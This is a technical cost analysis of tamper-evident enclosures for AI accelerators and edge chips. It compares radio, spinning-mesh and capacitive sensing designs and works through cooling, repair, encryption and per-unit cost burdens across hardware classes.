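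A follow-up paper, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025), deals with a legal problem. A system that transmits across 7 GHz of spectrum uses bands that regulators have allocated to others. With the wide band, the team detected a 0.3 mm needle inserted 20 mm deep into a desktop computer at all 250 positions they tried. With a band of only 20 MHz, they missed it at 77 percent of those positions. Both results again use a threshold chosen to exclude false alarms.

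The team then added a circuit board with 64 elements that each reflect radio waves in one of two ways. Across 50 random settings of this board, the narrow band's miss rate ranged from 36 to 70 percent. The team also found a way to choose good settings without knowing where an intrusion will occur, and changing the settings makes the pattern harder for an attacker to predict. Such boards are cheap to make, so narrow-band sensing would probably add little to parts costs. But even the lowest miss rate, 36 percent, is high compared with the wide band, which always detected the needle.

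Both experiments used only metal probes, a limitation that Petrie and Aarne also note for the original prototype. Unlike the capacitive cover, the design needs a battery.

The system's main advantage for expensive hardware is that a technician can open the case, replace a part and record a new reference, which would avoid most of the cost of lost repairs. But someone trustworthy has to be present when the reference is recorded, so some of the saving would go to paying inspectors.

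### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, consider the capacitive cover's electronics expensive and its size limited. Their design uses a cheap, coarse mesh that rotates around a stationary computer, which makes the mesh very hard to tamper with. An accelerometer on the rotor checks that it is turning at full speed. If the rotor slows or a track in the mesh breaks, the computer erases its secrets.

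The prototype uses ordinary circuit boards, a motor for hobby drones and an accelerometer made for cars. A lamp shining on solar cells powers the rotor's electronics, and an infrared link carries their data. The researchers say any university electronics lab could build such a device, but they don't add up the cost of the parts.

The prototype has room for one or two credit-card-sized Raspberry Pi computers. It spun at more than 1,000 revolutions per minute, but only when clamped to a workbench, because it vibrated. The power and data links worked at that speed, and the accelerometer readings closely matched theory. The team reports no detection or false-alarm rate for the complete device, so the case for its security is mostly an argument about how difficult an attack would be. The radio system, by contrast, has been tested against thousands of needles.

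Rotation helps most with cooling. The mesh only has to sweep past every point once per turn, so it can have gaps that let air through. In a conventional HSM, heat has to pass through resin. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a 5 cm square of fairly conductive resin, 5 mm thick, could carry about 30 watts with the chip 60°C hotter than the air. An ordinary processor cooler could in theory remove 600 watts under the same conditions, though that is still only half of what an Nvidia B200 gives off.

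The cylindrical shape is awkward for data centres. A server 45 cm wide and 9 cm high needs a cylinder at least 46 cm across to spin around it, which takes up the height of five such servers. All the cables and any cooling pipes would also have to enter through the hollow shaft, which is a 6 mm tube in the prototype. A much wider shaft could carry the links between accelerators, but the mesh moves slowly near the shaft and protects less well there. Götte and Scheuermann suggest protecting this area with more moving parts, which would add to the cost.

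Running costs are modest for large hardware. The authors estimate that the motor uses 10 watts, which they consider a high figure. That is under 1 percent of what a B200 uses and costs about $9 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The motor might double the power consumption of an edge module. Its bearings wear out, but a technician with the operator's authorisation could stop the device, repair it and restart it without special equipment.

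A project to develop an open-source inertial HSM received funding from April 2026, according to *Yanartas*, a grant page from NLnet, a foundation that funds open technology. The developers plan to publish the hardware files, firmware and documentation needed to build one. If they do, anyone could price the parts, at least for a device that protects cryptographic keys.

### Which hardware the designs could protect

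The server in the ten-day radio test has an outer surface of about 9,000 cm², equal to 46 of the covers used in the capacitive test. Two antennas and two cheap chips reached about 70 percent of the accessible positions in the server. Radio sensing is therefore likely to be much cheaper than a fine mesh for a whole server, while a mesh makes more sense for a single board.

Heat narrows the choice further, because the resin can carry away only an estimated 1.2 watts per square centimetre. A 1,200-watt accelerator would need 1,000 cm² of resin, far more than the surface of the chip. A full-length card has about 350 cm² on each face and could lose around 400 watts through one of them if many small chips spread the heat evenly. A fingernail-sized module with 1 cm² of surface could lose only 1.2 watts, so the smallest edge modules would need thinner resin or a metal path to the outside, even though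 they give off little heat. All these figures are optimistic because they don't account for moving the heat from the resin into the air.

| Design | Costs that grow with size | Costs fixed per enclosure | Hot flagship board | Board with many small chips | Fingernail-sized edge module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitive cover | Cover material, rejected covers, resin | Measuring circuit, deriving the first key | Unsuitable unless the heat has another way out | Promising if the heat is spread evenly | Too little randomness for a key at the tested density |
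| Radio sensing | Extra antennas for poorly covered areas | Radio chips, controller, battery, recording the reference | Promising around a whole air-cooled server; untested with liquid cooling | Promising around the whole server | Unsuitable at the tested frequencies |
| Spinning mesh | Mesh boards, motor, space in the data centre | Accelerometer, monitoring circuit, data link | Air cooling helps, but the shape and cables are serious problems | Possible in a purpose-built cabinet | Unsuitable because of the motor's size and power use |

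Radio sensing fails for the smallest modules because its sensitivity drops within about a quarter of a wavelength of the walls. At 9 GHz that distance is 8 mm, so a box less than 16 mm thick has no fully sensitive region. Higher frequencies would shrink the low-sensitivity zone, and Staat and colleagues note that suitable chips are getting cheaper because of 5G and radar. For a fingernail-sized module, though, protection built into the chip package, as AMD plans for its edge chips, seems more practical than any of these enclosures.

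### Prototypes for GPUs and AI servers

Work aimed directly at AI hardware has produced much less public data. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned Petrie and Aarne's study of technical options. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists projects with grants of up to £500,000. One project is on hardware-level verification of AI safety, but no project title mentions an enclosure. ARIA also offered up to £20,000 each for exploratory projects of about three months. A grant that size could pay for a sensor demonstration, but hardly for the hundreds of server-years needed to measure false alarms.

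At BSides Las Vegas 2025, a security conference, researchers presented a way to use commercially available products to destroy a GPU in response to tampering. They say it can be deployed immediately and suggest that manufacturers could package valuable chips with it at the factory. The method still needs a reliable sensor to trigger it.

TamperSec's product is closer to a complete enclosure. The company mentions sensor layers, networks of conductive traces and shielding in a hiring notice, so the product probably uses some kind of mesh. TamperSec claims the product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, but does not seem to have published test results, a price or a bill of materials.

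The notice does give salaries, which allow a rough estimate of part of the one-off cost. TamperSec offered £45,000 to £65,000 for an electronic engineer in London and £50,000 to £70,000 for an embedded systems engineer. At the midpoints, employing both for two years costs £230,000 in basic pay, which is £2.30 per unit over 100,000 enclosures or £230 over a thousand. A real project would also need more people, equipment, testing and certification. But even ten times the amount would add only £23 per accelerator in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, each in its own enclosure.

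## Design studies for AI accelerators: cost targets, cooling and repair

Engineers who study tamper protection for AI accelerators mostly expect it to add little to the price of a flagship chip. Their published designs contain cost targets and rough estimates but no priced list of parts. The most detailed designs are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which put an accelerator and a guarantee processor inside one secure enclosure. Petrie and colleagues expected the guarantee processor to be cheap relative to the accelerator. They also saw no major reason for the enclosure to have a high marginal cost, though they said this depends on the design.

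In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues consider a small percentage increase in price plausible because leading AI chips are already expensive. That reasoning doesn't apply to cheap chips. O'Gara and colleagues also expect drawbacks beyond the price, such as blocked maintenance and false alarms that interrupt training.

Other studies report development time or inconvenience instead of a price. CNAS estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of technical effort to make the hardware secure enough. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, describes a data centre that protects AI models from theft and that operators could build today with proven technology. Its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would rule out many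 ordinary customers, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Ansari criticises policy proposals for ignoring cost, but his feasibility ratings also leave out chip area, power consumption and manufacturing complexity.

### How much extra cost developers might accept

Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent would be tolerable in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulations require the protection, and 20 percent if it has high-level support. Those increases come to $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000 on a $30,000 accelerator, and $1 to $2, $5 and $20 on a $100 chip. They don't base the percentages on data about what buyers will pay.

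The design goal applies to the total cost of a data centre, which also includes buildings, power supplies, cooling and networks. If accelerators make up half of that total, 5 percent of the total equals 10 percent of the accelerators' price. The allowance on a $30,000 accelerator then rises from $1,500 to $3,000, and the lowest accelerator price at which an added $100 meets the goal falls from $2,000 to $1,000.

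Comparing the enclosure's cost with the price of the whole system would help edge modules even more. A $250 module may control a $10,000 robot, and 5 percent of the robot's price is $500. But adding a $500 enclosure would triple the module's price, and robot makers can often choose between modules, so the protected one would sell badly unless the rules applied to its competitors too. The cost burden, which divides by the accelerator's price alone, is a stricter test but probably a more realistic one wherever buyers can switch to unprotected hardware.

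### Development costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major effort by an outside developer to build a working flexHEG system for leading accelerators would cost $10 million to $100 million. The system would include a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor and the software that checks an accelerator's work. Spread over a million accelerators, the development cost is $10 to $100 each. Over 10,000, it is $1,000 to $10,000 each, which would be hard to justify even for a flagship.

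Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. Their estimates for all the projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years before integration, so the enclosure accounts for 4 to 11 percent of the work. At $250,000 per person-year, adapting the enclosure would cost $0.5 million to $2.5 million, a range that includes the $2 million assumed earlier for engineering, testing and certification.

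That money would buy a fairly modest enclosure. The project would start from seals, locks and cameras, and would mainly produce a recommended design and evidence that it works, ideally including tests by hired attackers. An enclosure that can disable an accelerator before a hostile state gets inside would take more work, and Petrie and Aarne suggest treating it as a separate project, perhaps for governments with access to classified research.

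CNAS doesn't say how many people the 18 months to four years of work would require. If it took 100 engineers at $300,000 a year each, the work would cost $45 million to $120 million, roughly matching the upper half of Petrie and Aarne's range. CNAS also suggests that academic and commercial security laboratories could develop the enclosures and that NIST could publish reference designs. A shared design would help low-volume products most.

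Developers must also decide whether to build protection into new accelerators or add it to existing ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected accelerators in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. Adding it afterwards is faster but involves labour on every machine. Each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds four accelerators, so an hour of a technician's time at $100 would cost $25 per accelerator. Reaching a single edge module inside a factory robot could easily take the same hour and cost $100.

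### Four ways to let the heat out

In ordinary liquid cooling, a metal cold plate sits on the chip, and coolant flowing through the plate carries the heat away. A designer can put the enclosure's barrier between the chip and the cold plate. The pipes and plate then stay outside, where a technician can replace them without breaking the seal. But all the heat has to pass through the barrier, so the barrier has to be thin and conduct heat very well.

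A barrier around both the chip and the cold plate can be thicker and doesn't need to conduct heat well, because coolant carries the heat out through pipes. Each pipe needs a hole in the barrier, and Petrie and Aarne suggest protecting these holes with a layer that lets liquid through but keeps tools out. Enclosing the cold plate makes the barrier easier to build but puts more plumbing inside the sealed box, where a leak would be hard to repair.

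Air-cooled hardware needs larger openings. Petrie and Aarne propose filling them with metallised foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor, similar in principle to the one Staat and colleagues tested in a server, could detect changes in the foam's shape.

Foam resists airflow, so the fans need more power. Removing 700 watts of heat with air that warms by 15°C takes about 39 litres of air a second. If the foam adds 200 pascals of pressure and the fans are 40 percent efficient, they use an extra 19 watts, or about $17 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Dust might cost more, because it could block the foam and perhaps change the radio pattern enough to cause a false alarm.

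The remaining option is a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure. The liquid carries heat from the cold plates to a heat exchanger at the wall, where the heat passes through metal into a separate stream of water outside. No coolant crosses the barrier, although power and data cables still do. The enclosure needs its own pump and heat exchanger, and the pump may fail while sealed inside.

The cost of a closed cooling loop depends heavily on how many accelerators share it. Liquid-cooled data centres commonly use heat exchangers to separate the coolant in their racks from the building's water, so a rack-sized enclosure might need little more than a protected version of equipment the operator would buy anyway. A pump and heat exchanger for a single $1,000 card would be much harder to justify.

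### Why hot chips need more expensive enclosures

Petrie and colleagues use a block of copper to illustrate how hard it is to conduct heat through a barrier. The temperature difference across the block is

ΔT = PL / (kA)

where P is the heat in watts, L the thickness of the block, A its area and k the thermal conductivity of copper, about 401 watts per metre per degree. Their example has 700 watts passing from a chip of 820 mm² through 2 cm of copper, which gives a difference of about 43°C. With the outside of the block at 20°C, the chip would be a little above 60°C. With the outside at 40°C, it would be above 80°C, which leaves little room for the other parts of the cooling system to add their own temperature differences.

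A 10-watt chip of 100 mm² would produce a temperature difference of only 5°C across the same thickness, because it gives off 0.1 watts per square millimetre, compared with 0.85 for the flagship. Low power helps only if the heat has enough area to escape through. If the same 10 watts came from a chip of 12 mm², the difference would be about 42°C, almost as large as for the flagship.

A solid copper barrier could also be much thinner than 2 cm. At 2 mm, the flagship's temperature difference falls to about 4°C. But copper alone can't sense an intrusion, and the flexible circuits that can sense one contain plastic, which conducts heat roughly a thousand times worse. A plastic film 0.25 mm thick with a conductivity of 0.3, placed directly on the chip, wouldn't work for either chip, because it would produce a theoretical temperature difference of about 700°C for the flagship and 83°C for the small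 chip.

The designer can solve this by spreading the heat before it reaches the sensor. If a metal plate spreads the small chip's 10 watts evenly over 30 cm², the temperature difference across the film drops to 3°C. Spreading 700 watts over 350 cm², about one face of a full-length card, reduces it to 17°C. For the 1,200 watts of an Nvidia B200, the difference over the same area would be 29°C, which is a lot to add to a cooling system that is already heavily loaded.

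A 2 mm copper plate might be enough for the small chip. It would weigh about 50 grams and contain less than a dollar's worth of metal. The flagship needs a thicker plate because the heat has further to travel from the centre to the edges. A 2 cm copper plate with an area of 350 cm² would weigh more than 6 kg and contain roughly $60 to $90 of copper. A designer would probably choose a vapour chamber, a flat sealed vessel in which a liquid evaporates at the hot spot and condenses elsewhere. It weighs less than a plain plate but costs more to make.

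Cooling is likely to cost much more for a flagship accelerator than for a small module, perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars compared with a dollar or so. It may still be a similar share of the price, since $300 is 1 percent of a $30,000 accelerator and $1 is 1 percent of a $100 module.

### Repairing a sealed box

If each accelerator in an enclosure has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of n accelerators fails that year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

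| Accelerators in the enclosure | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Average number of failures in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 34% | 0.4 |
| 72 | 98% | 3.6 |

The 5 percent is only an illustration, but data from Meta suggest a rough upper limit. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 model, which reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 20 interruptions a year per 100 accelerators. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems, so hardware caused at most about 15 a year per 100 accelerators.

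Accelerators probably need replacing less often, because a faulty cable or server part can also stop a training run, and a restart may clear some faults. But a rack-sized enclosure contains cables and server parts too, so the higher figure may be more accurate for it. Petrie and Aarne list maintenance frequency, and how far operators could reduce it, among the uncertainties that most need investigation.

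Petrie and colleagues note that if each enclosure held one accelerator, an operator could swap out a faulty one in the same way as now. The operator would lose the chance to repair it, but not the use of any working accelerators. If each enclosure held eight, throwing away the whole box at the first failure would waste nearly 30 percent of the accelerators' value in the first year.

An operator could instead leave the box closed and keep using the accelerators that still work. If 5 percent failed each year, the operator would lose about 10 percent of the accelerators' total computing time over four years. That is twice the 5 percent loss that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable under regulation, before adding the cost of the enclosure.

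Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, much as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. To have a 95 percent chance of keeping 72 accelerators working for a year, an operator would need about 7 spares, if the spares fail at the same rate as the rest. For four years, it would need about 24, which would increase the total by a third. The spares can do useful work until something breaks, but the operator has to buy, power and cool them.

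Spares also work better in some networks than in others. In an NVL72 rack, the accelerators communicate through central switches, so the rest can keep working fairly easily when one fails. Google connects its TPU accelerators in a grid, so data has to travel around a failed device.

Opening the box under supervision looks much cheaper, at least in a large data centre. If 5 percent of 100,000 accelerators failed each year, technicians would have about 5,000 to deal with, or 14 a day. If each repair took two hours of an inspector's time, six full-time inspectors could cover the work. At the IAEA's average spending of about €224,000 per staff member, they would cost €1.3 million a year, or €13 per accelerator. New seals would add to this, and a design whose sensor doesn't survive opening would need a new sensor each time.

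An owner could use a supervised repair as cover for tampering, so Petrie and Aarne want strict procedures for access during maintenance. Opening boxes less often would also help. If operators opened each 72-accelerator rack twice a year and replaced everything that had failed since the last visit, a site with 100,000 accelerators would need about 2,800 openings a year instead of 5,000. On average, a little over 1 percent of the accelerators would be out of action awaiting repair.

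A site with only 100 accelerators would have about five failures a year, too few to justify employing a resident inspector. It could save its repairs for a routine inspection or send faulty units back to the manufacturer. Owners of cheap modules would probably throw faulty ones away, as many already do, so the enclosure would add little to their losses. Repair is therefore less of a problem for cheap hardware in separate enclosures than for expensive hardware in large ones.

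False alarms have a similar effect if the enclosure disables the accelerator. One false alarm a year per 1,000 enclosures would destroy an average of $30 of hardware a year per flagship and 10 cents per $100 chip. In an enclosure with 72 flagships, one false alarm could destroy more than $2 million of hardware.

### The guarantee processor and encryption

The guarantee processor can check an accelerator by repeating a random sample of its calculations and comparing the results. To meet the target mentioned earlier, it would have to match one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processing blocks, or about half a percent of the chip's computing power, though Petrie and Aarne think less could suffice. If cost were proportional to computing power, the processor would cost about $156 for a $30,000 accelerator and 52 cents for a $100 chip.

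Other parts of the guarantee processor hardly shrink. It needs a secure clock, a random number generator, circuits for digital signatures and protection against attackers who manipulate its power supply. Petrie and Aarne also want it to store months of records. They estimate that an accelerator may run about 10 programs a second, each taking a kilobyte to describe, which adds up to 78 gigabytes in 90 days. The volume depends on how many programs the accelerator runs, not on how much arithmetic each one contains, so a slow chip that runs many small programs could need as much storage as a flagship.

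Ansari reviews a different approach by Petrie, which spreads thousands of small security circuits across the accelerator chip itself. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors and could disable part of the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. On a chip with 5 billion transistors, they would take up 8 percent, so a cheap chip would have to use fewer. Ansari thinks the estimate of 40,000 is tight even for large chips, because protecting the circuits from attack would take more transistors.

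Encryption can take more computation than checking. Data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption so that nobody can read or alter it, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform about 2 quadrillion simple operations a second. Encrypting the 900 gigabytes a second that NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators, can carry would take roughly 3 percent of that capacity. Encrypting the 128 gigabytes a second on the slower PCIe connection to the rest of the server would take about 0.5 percent.

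If encryption took 3 percent of a $30,000 accelerator's useful capacity, the loss would be worth $900, probably much more than the tamper sensors cost. Dedicated encryption circuits should be cheaper, and the H100 already has them for PCIe. Buyers of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, which encrypts its connections, already pay for most of what an enclosure would need. For hardware without such circuits, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking the authenticity of random pieces of data, which costs much less but gives only partial protection.

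Small chips usually exchange far less data with the outside world. An edge chip that performs 40 trillion operations a second and sends out 1 gigabyte a second would need only about 0.2 percent of its capacity for encryption. It loses this advantage if the enclosure leaves out its memory. Encrypting 70 gigabytes a second of memory traffic would take about 13 percent of the chip's capacity without dedicated circuits. The corresponding figure for an H100 is 11 percent, but its memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a barrier around the package protects both. For an edge module, a slightly larger enclosure that includes the memory may be cheaper than a smaller one that doesn't.

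## Calculated cost per accelerator in each hardware class

Combining the costs of sensors, cooling, repair and inspection with current accelerator prices gives a rough cost burden for each hardware class. The prices are reasonably well known, at least for Nvidia's products, but most of the enclosure costs are assumptions, so the results are better for comparing classes than for predicting actual costs.

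### Accelerator prices in late 2026

Nvidia has never confirmed a list price for the racks that hold its flagship accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware. The most detailed public figure for Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, is an estimate from the bank Morgan Stanley, which puts a rack of 72 accelerators at $7.8 million, as Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. The accelerators make up almost $4 million of that, or about $55,000 each. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* points out that these are estimates of what cloud companies pay, not what Nvidia spends.

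The $55,000 excludes memory, which costs another $2 million per rack, or about $28,000 per accelerator, though some of that memory serves the rack's ordinary processors. Tom's Hardware reports lower quotes of $5 million to $7 million per rack. Even at $5 million, an accelerator and its share of everything else in the rack cost $69,000, so $55,000 is a fairly cautious price to use.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the older B200 costs about $6,400 to manufacture, including $2,900 for memory and $1,100 for packaging (*NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*). It estimates Nvidia's margin on the chip at about 80 percent, which implies a price of about $32,000. Epoch AI thinks the real margin is probably lower, because Nvidia sells most of these accelerators as part of larger systems.

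A memory shortage has raised the prices of cheaper hardware too. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, cost about $7,600 at pre-order in early 2025 and $16,000 by August 2026, according to TechSpot. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* lists prices for Nvidia's whole range of edge modules before and after the July 2026 increase. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA L4 GPU*, a cloud provider's guide, lists the L4, a low-power inference card, at $2,000 to $3,000.

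The RTX PRO 5500 is a less powerful workstation card that Nvidia may still sell to China. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters story, reports a bulk price of about $11,400.

| Hardware class | Product | Price | Power | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Nvidia Rubin | $55,000 without memory | Over 1,000 W | 185,000–290,000 in the first quarter of sales |
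| Flagship | Nvidia B200 | $32,000 | Up to 1,200 W | 4.5–5.0 million, counting all Blackwell accelerators |
| Mid-priced card | RTX PRO 6000 | $16,000 | 600 W | 500,000 (assumed) |
| Mid-priced card | RTX PRO 5500 | $11,400 in bulk | 600 W | At most 3 million in 2027 |
| Mid-priced card | L4 | $2,000–3,000 | Under 75 W | 200,000 (assumed) |
| Edge module | Jetson T5000 | $4,999 | Up to about 130 W | 100,000 (assumed) |
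| Edge module | Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | $399 | 5–15 W in ordinary use | 200,000 (assumed) |
| Cheap inference chip | Small chip on its own card | $100 (assumed) | A few watts | 1 million (assumed) |
| Many-chip board | 16 small chips | $150 per chip (assumed) | Tens of watts | 100,000 boards (assumed) |

Real products match the last two rows, though their prices are harder to find. *Edge AI Goes Mass Market*, from Hailo, an Israeli maker of low-power inference chips, mentions single chips, small plug-in modules and a full PCIe card called the Century, but gives no prices.

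### If every enclosure cost $200

The simplest calculation uses a fixed enclosure cost of $200 per accelerator. That adds 0.5 percent to the price of a $40,000 accelerator, 5 percent to a $4,000 one and 50 percent to a $400 one. If developers accept an increase of at most 2 percent, the accelerator must cost at least $10,000. The minimum falls to $4,000 with a 5 percent limit and $1,000 with a 20 percent limit. These limits are Petrie and Aarne's guesses at what developers might accept, and the 2 percent figure is the top of their 1 to 2 percent range for typical circumstances.

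At current prices, a $200 enclosure would add 0.4 percent to the cost of a Rubin, 1.8 percent to an RTX PRO 5500, 4 percent to a Jetson T5000, 8 percent to a $2,500 L4 and 50 percent to an Orin Nano. With a 5 percent limit, the T5000 would pass and the L4 would fail, even though the T5000 goes into robots and the L4 into data centres. Edge modules now range from $199 to $4,999, so some would pass a cost-based limit and others would fail.

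### Letting the cost vary with the hardware

A palm-sized module doesn't need a $200 enclosure, and a kilowatt accelerator may need a more expensive one. The formula introduced at the start treated the cost of building an enclosure as a single number, B. Splitting it up gives

c = F/N + (E + mS + H)/n + R

Here c is still the added cost per accelerator, F the one-off cost, N the number of accelerators that share it, n the number in each enclosure, and R the cost of inspection and lost repairs per accelerator. The new terms are

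- E, the cost of the electronics in one enclosure, including the sensors, any battery and the guarantee processor
- m, the cost of the barrier per square centimetre, and S, its surface area
- H, the cost of cooling and assembly for one enclosure.

All the enclosure costs in the next table are assumptions. F is $10 million for the Rubin and the RTX PRO 5500, which are hard to cool, and $2 million for everything else. The barrier costs 5 cents per square centimetre, a rough guess for flexible circuit board in large quantities. The electronics start at $15 and cost more for faster accelerators, because the guarantee processor has to keep up with them. R is zero for now.

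| Hardware | F/N | E | mS | H | n | Added cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, in a tray of four | $10 | $600 | $400 | $1,200 | 4 | $560 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | $20 | $100 | $50 | $80 | 1 | $250 |
| Jetson T5000 | $20 | $40 | $10 | $15 | 1 | $85 |
| L4 | $10 | $40 | $15 | $15 | 1 | $80 |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | $10 | $15 | $5 | $5 | 1 | $35 |
| Cheap inference chip | $2 | $15 | $2 | $1 | 1 | $20 |
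| 16-chip board | $1.25 | $40 | $50 | $30 | 16 | $8.75 |

The Rubin tray's enclosure costs $2,200, or $550 for each of its four accelerators, and the one-off cost adds $10 per accelerator. For each accelerator, the burden is the total cost divided by the accelerator's price, and the break-even price is the total cost divided by the largest acceptable burden.

| Hardware | Price | Burden | Break-even price at 2% | At 5% | At 20% |
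|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | $55,000 | 1.0% | $28,000 | $11,200 | $2,800 |
| Jetson T5000 | $4,999 | 1.7% | $4,250 | $1,700 | $425 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | $11,400 | 2.2% | $12,500 | $5,000 | $1,250 |
| L4 | $2,500 | 3.2% | $4,000 | $1,600 | $400 |
| 16-chip board, per chip | $150 | 5.8% | $440 | $175 | $44 |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | $399 | 8.8% | $1,750 | $700 | $175 |
| Cheap inference chip | $100 | 20% | $1,000 | $400 | $100 |

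The Rubin costs 550 times as much as the cheap $100 chip, but its enclosure costs only 28 times as much. The cheap chip's $20 enclosure equals 20 percent of the chip's price, down from 200 percent under the flat $200 cost, but that is still by far the highest percentage of any hardware class.

The break-even price also varies by accelerator. With a 5 percent limit, it is $11,200 for one as hot and fast as a Rubin and $400 for a small chip. A regulator who applied the $11,200 threshold to every accelerator would exempt the T5000 and the L4, although both could bear the cost.

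An enclosure's relative cost also changes when accelerator prices do. The cheapest module on Notebookcheck's list, the Jetson Nano, cost $99 until July 2026 and now costs $199. A $20 enclosure would have added about 20 percent to the old price but would add only about 10 percent to the new one, although neither the module nor the enclosure has improved. If memory gets cheaper again, enclosures that were affordable for some hardware in 2026 may become too expensive for it.

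Sellers with high margins could absorb the cost instead of passing it on. An added $560 is almost 9 percent of the B200's manufacturing cost but about 2 percent of the $25,600 difference between that cost and the implied price. If the maker of a $399 module had a 30 percent margin, or about $120, a $35 enclosure would take up more than a quarter of it.

### How much volume helps

A one-off cost of $10 million spread over only 20,000 accelerators comes to $500 each, which is 0.9 percent of the price of a Rubin but more than the price of an Orin Nano.

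Flagships sell in large enough numbers to make the one-off cost per unit unimportant. Epoch AI's model assumes shipments of 4.5 million to 5.0 million Blackwell accelerators, so a one-off cost of $10 million would come to about $2 each if they all used one enclosure design. For Rubin, Nvidia forecasts sales of $20 billion in the first quarter of shipments (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*). At $5 million to $7.8 million per rack, that is about 2,600 to 4,000 racks, or 185,000 to 290,000 accelerators. Spread over that quarter's accelerators alone, the same $10 million would come to between $35 and $54 each.

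The number of cards sold can depend more on supply than on demand. Chinese customers have ordered more than six million RTX PRO 5500 cards, but BNN Bloomberg reports that Nvidia may be able to make no more than three million in 2027. A more recent story, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, suggests that far fewer will reach China. One percent of six million is 60,000 cards. If a protected version were sold only to those customers, $10 million would come to about $167 per card, or only 1.5 percent of the card's price, compared with $3 per card over three million cards.

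Cheap hardware needs much higher volumes to spread the one-off cost, F. If F is $2 million, it alone exceeds a 5 percent burden on production runs below about 730 units for Rubin, about 100,000 for the Orin Nano and 400,000 for a $100 chip.

The variety of edge modules raises the design cost per module. Notebookcheck's price list contains 16 of them, not counting developer kits. Designing a separate enclosure for each, at $2 million per design, would cost $32 million, or $32 per module if Nvidia sold a million modules in total. The modules are too different to share a single design, which would cost $2 per module, but some do have the same shape. The Jetson Orin Nano 2, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in August, has the same form factor as its predecessor and uses 40 percent less power at the same performance. An enclosure that can cool the old module could probably hold the new one too, perhaps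 after some retesting.

### Sharing an enclosure

When a box doubles in length, width and height, its volume grows eightfold but its surface area only fourfold. Eight accelerators in one large box therefore need half as much barrier each as they would in eight small boxes of the same shape.

Stacking flat hardware saves even more, because most of its surface is on the top and bottom. A server tray measuring 45 by 80 by 4.5 cm has a surface area of about 8,300 cm². Eight separate trays have a total of 66,600 cm², but a stack of eight has 16,200 cm², about a quarter as much.

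Sharing the electronics can save more than sharing the barrier. Suppose a board carries 16 chips at $150 each, or $2,400 in total, and a separate enclosure for each chip costs $40. This is more than the $20 assumed for a chip on its own card, because 16 enclosures are awkward to fit on a crowded board. The separate enclosures would add $640, or 27 percent, to the cost of the chips. One $120 enclosure around the whole board would add 5 percent. Even at $20 each, separate enclosures would add 13 percent.

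The 5 percent excludes one-off costs. Spreading $2 million of these costs over 100,000 boards adds $20 per board, which raises the burden to the 5.8 percent in the table. Spreading them over 10,000 boards adds $200 per board, more than the enclosure itself costs, and raises the burden to 13 percent.

Failures also reduce the saving. At the illustrative 5 percent annual failure rate used earlier, an owner who never replaced a chip would lose about 10 percent of the board's computing time over four years. That time is worth $15 per chip, less than half of the $32.50 per chip that the shared enclosure saves. The loss due to the enclosure is probably smaller, because makers usually solder such chips to the board and few owners would replace one even without the enclosure.

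Sharing an enclosure among many chips makes financial sense only if the board can keep running when a chip dies. A board with 16 chips has a 56 percent chance of at least one chip failing within a year. If the owner then had to throw away the whole board, the working chips lost with it would cost an average of about $76 per chip on the board in the first year alone.

Larger boxes look less attractive for flagships. A barrier of about 27,000 cm² around a stack of 18 trays, holding 72 accelerators, would cost $19 per accelerator, which is $81 less than the $100 for separate trays. But if inspectors opened the rack only twice a year, a little over 1 percent of the accelerators would be waiting for repair at any time, and 1 percent of a $55,000 accelerator's working life is worth $550. For the rack to be worthwhile, it would also have to save several hundred dollars per accelerator on cooling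 and electronics, or inspectors would have to open it more often.

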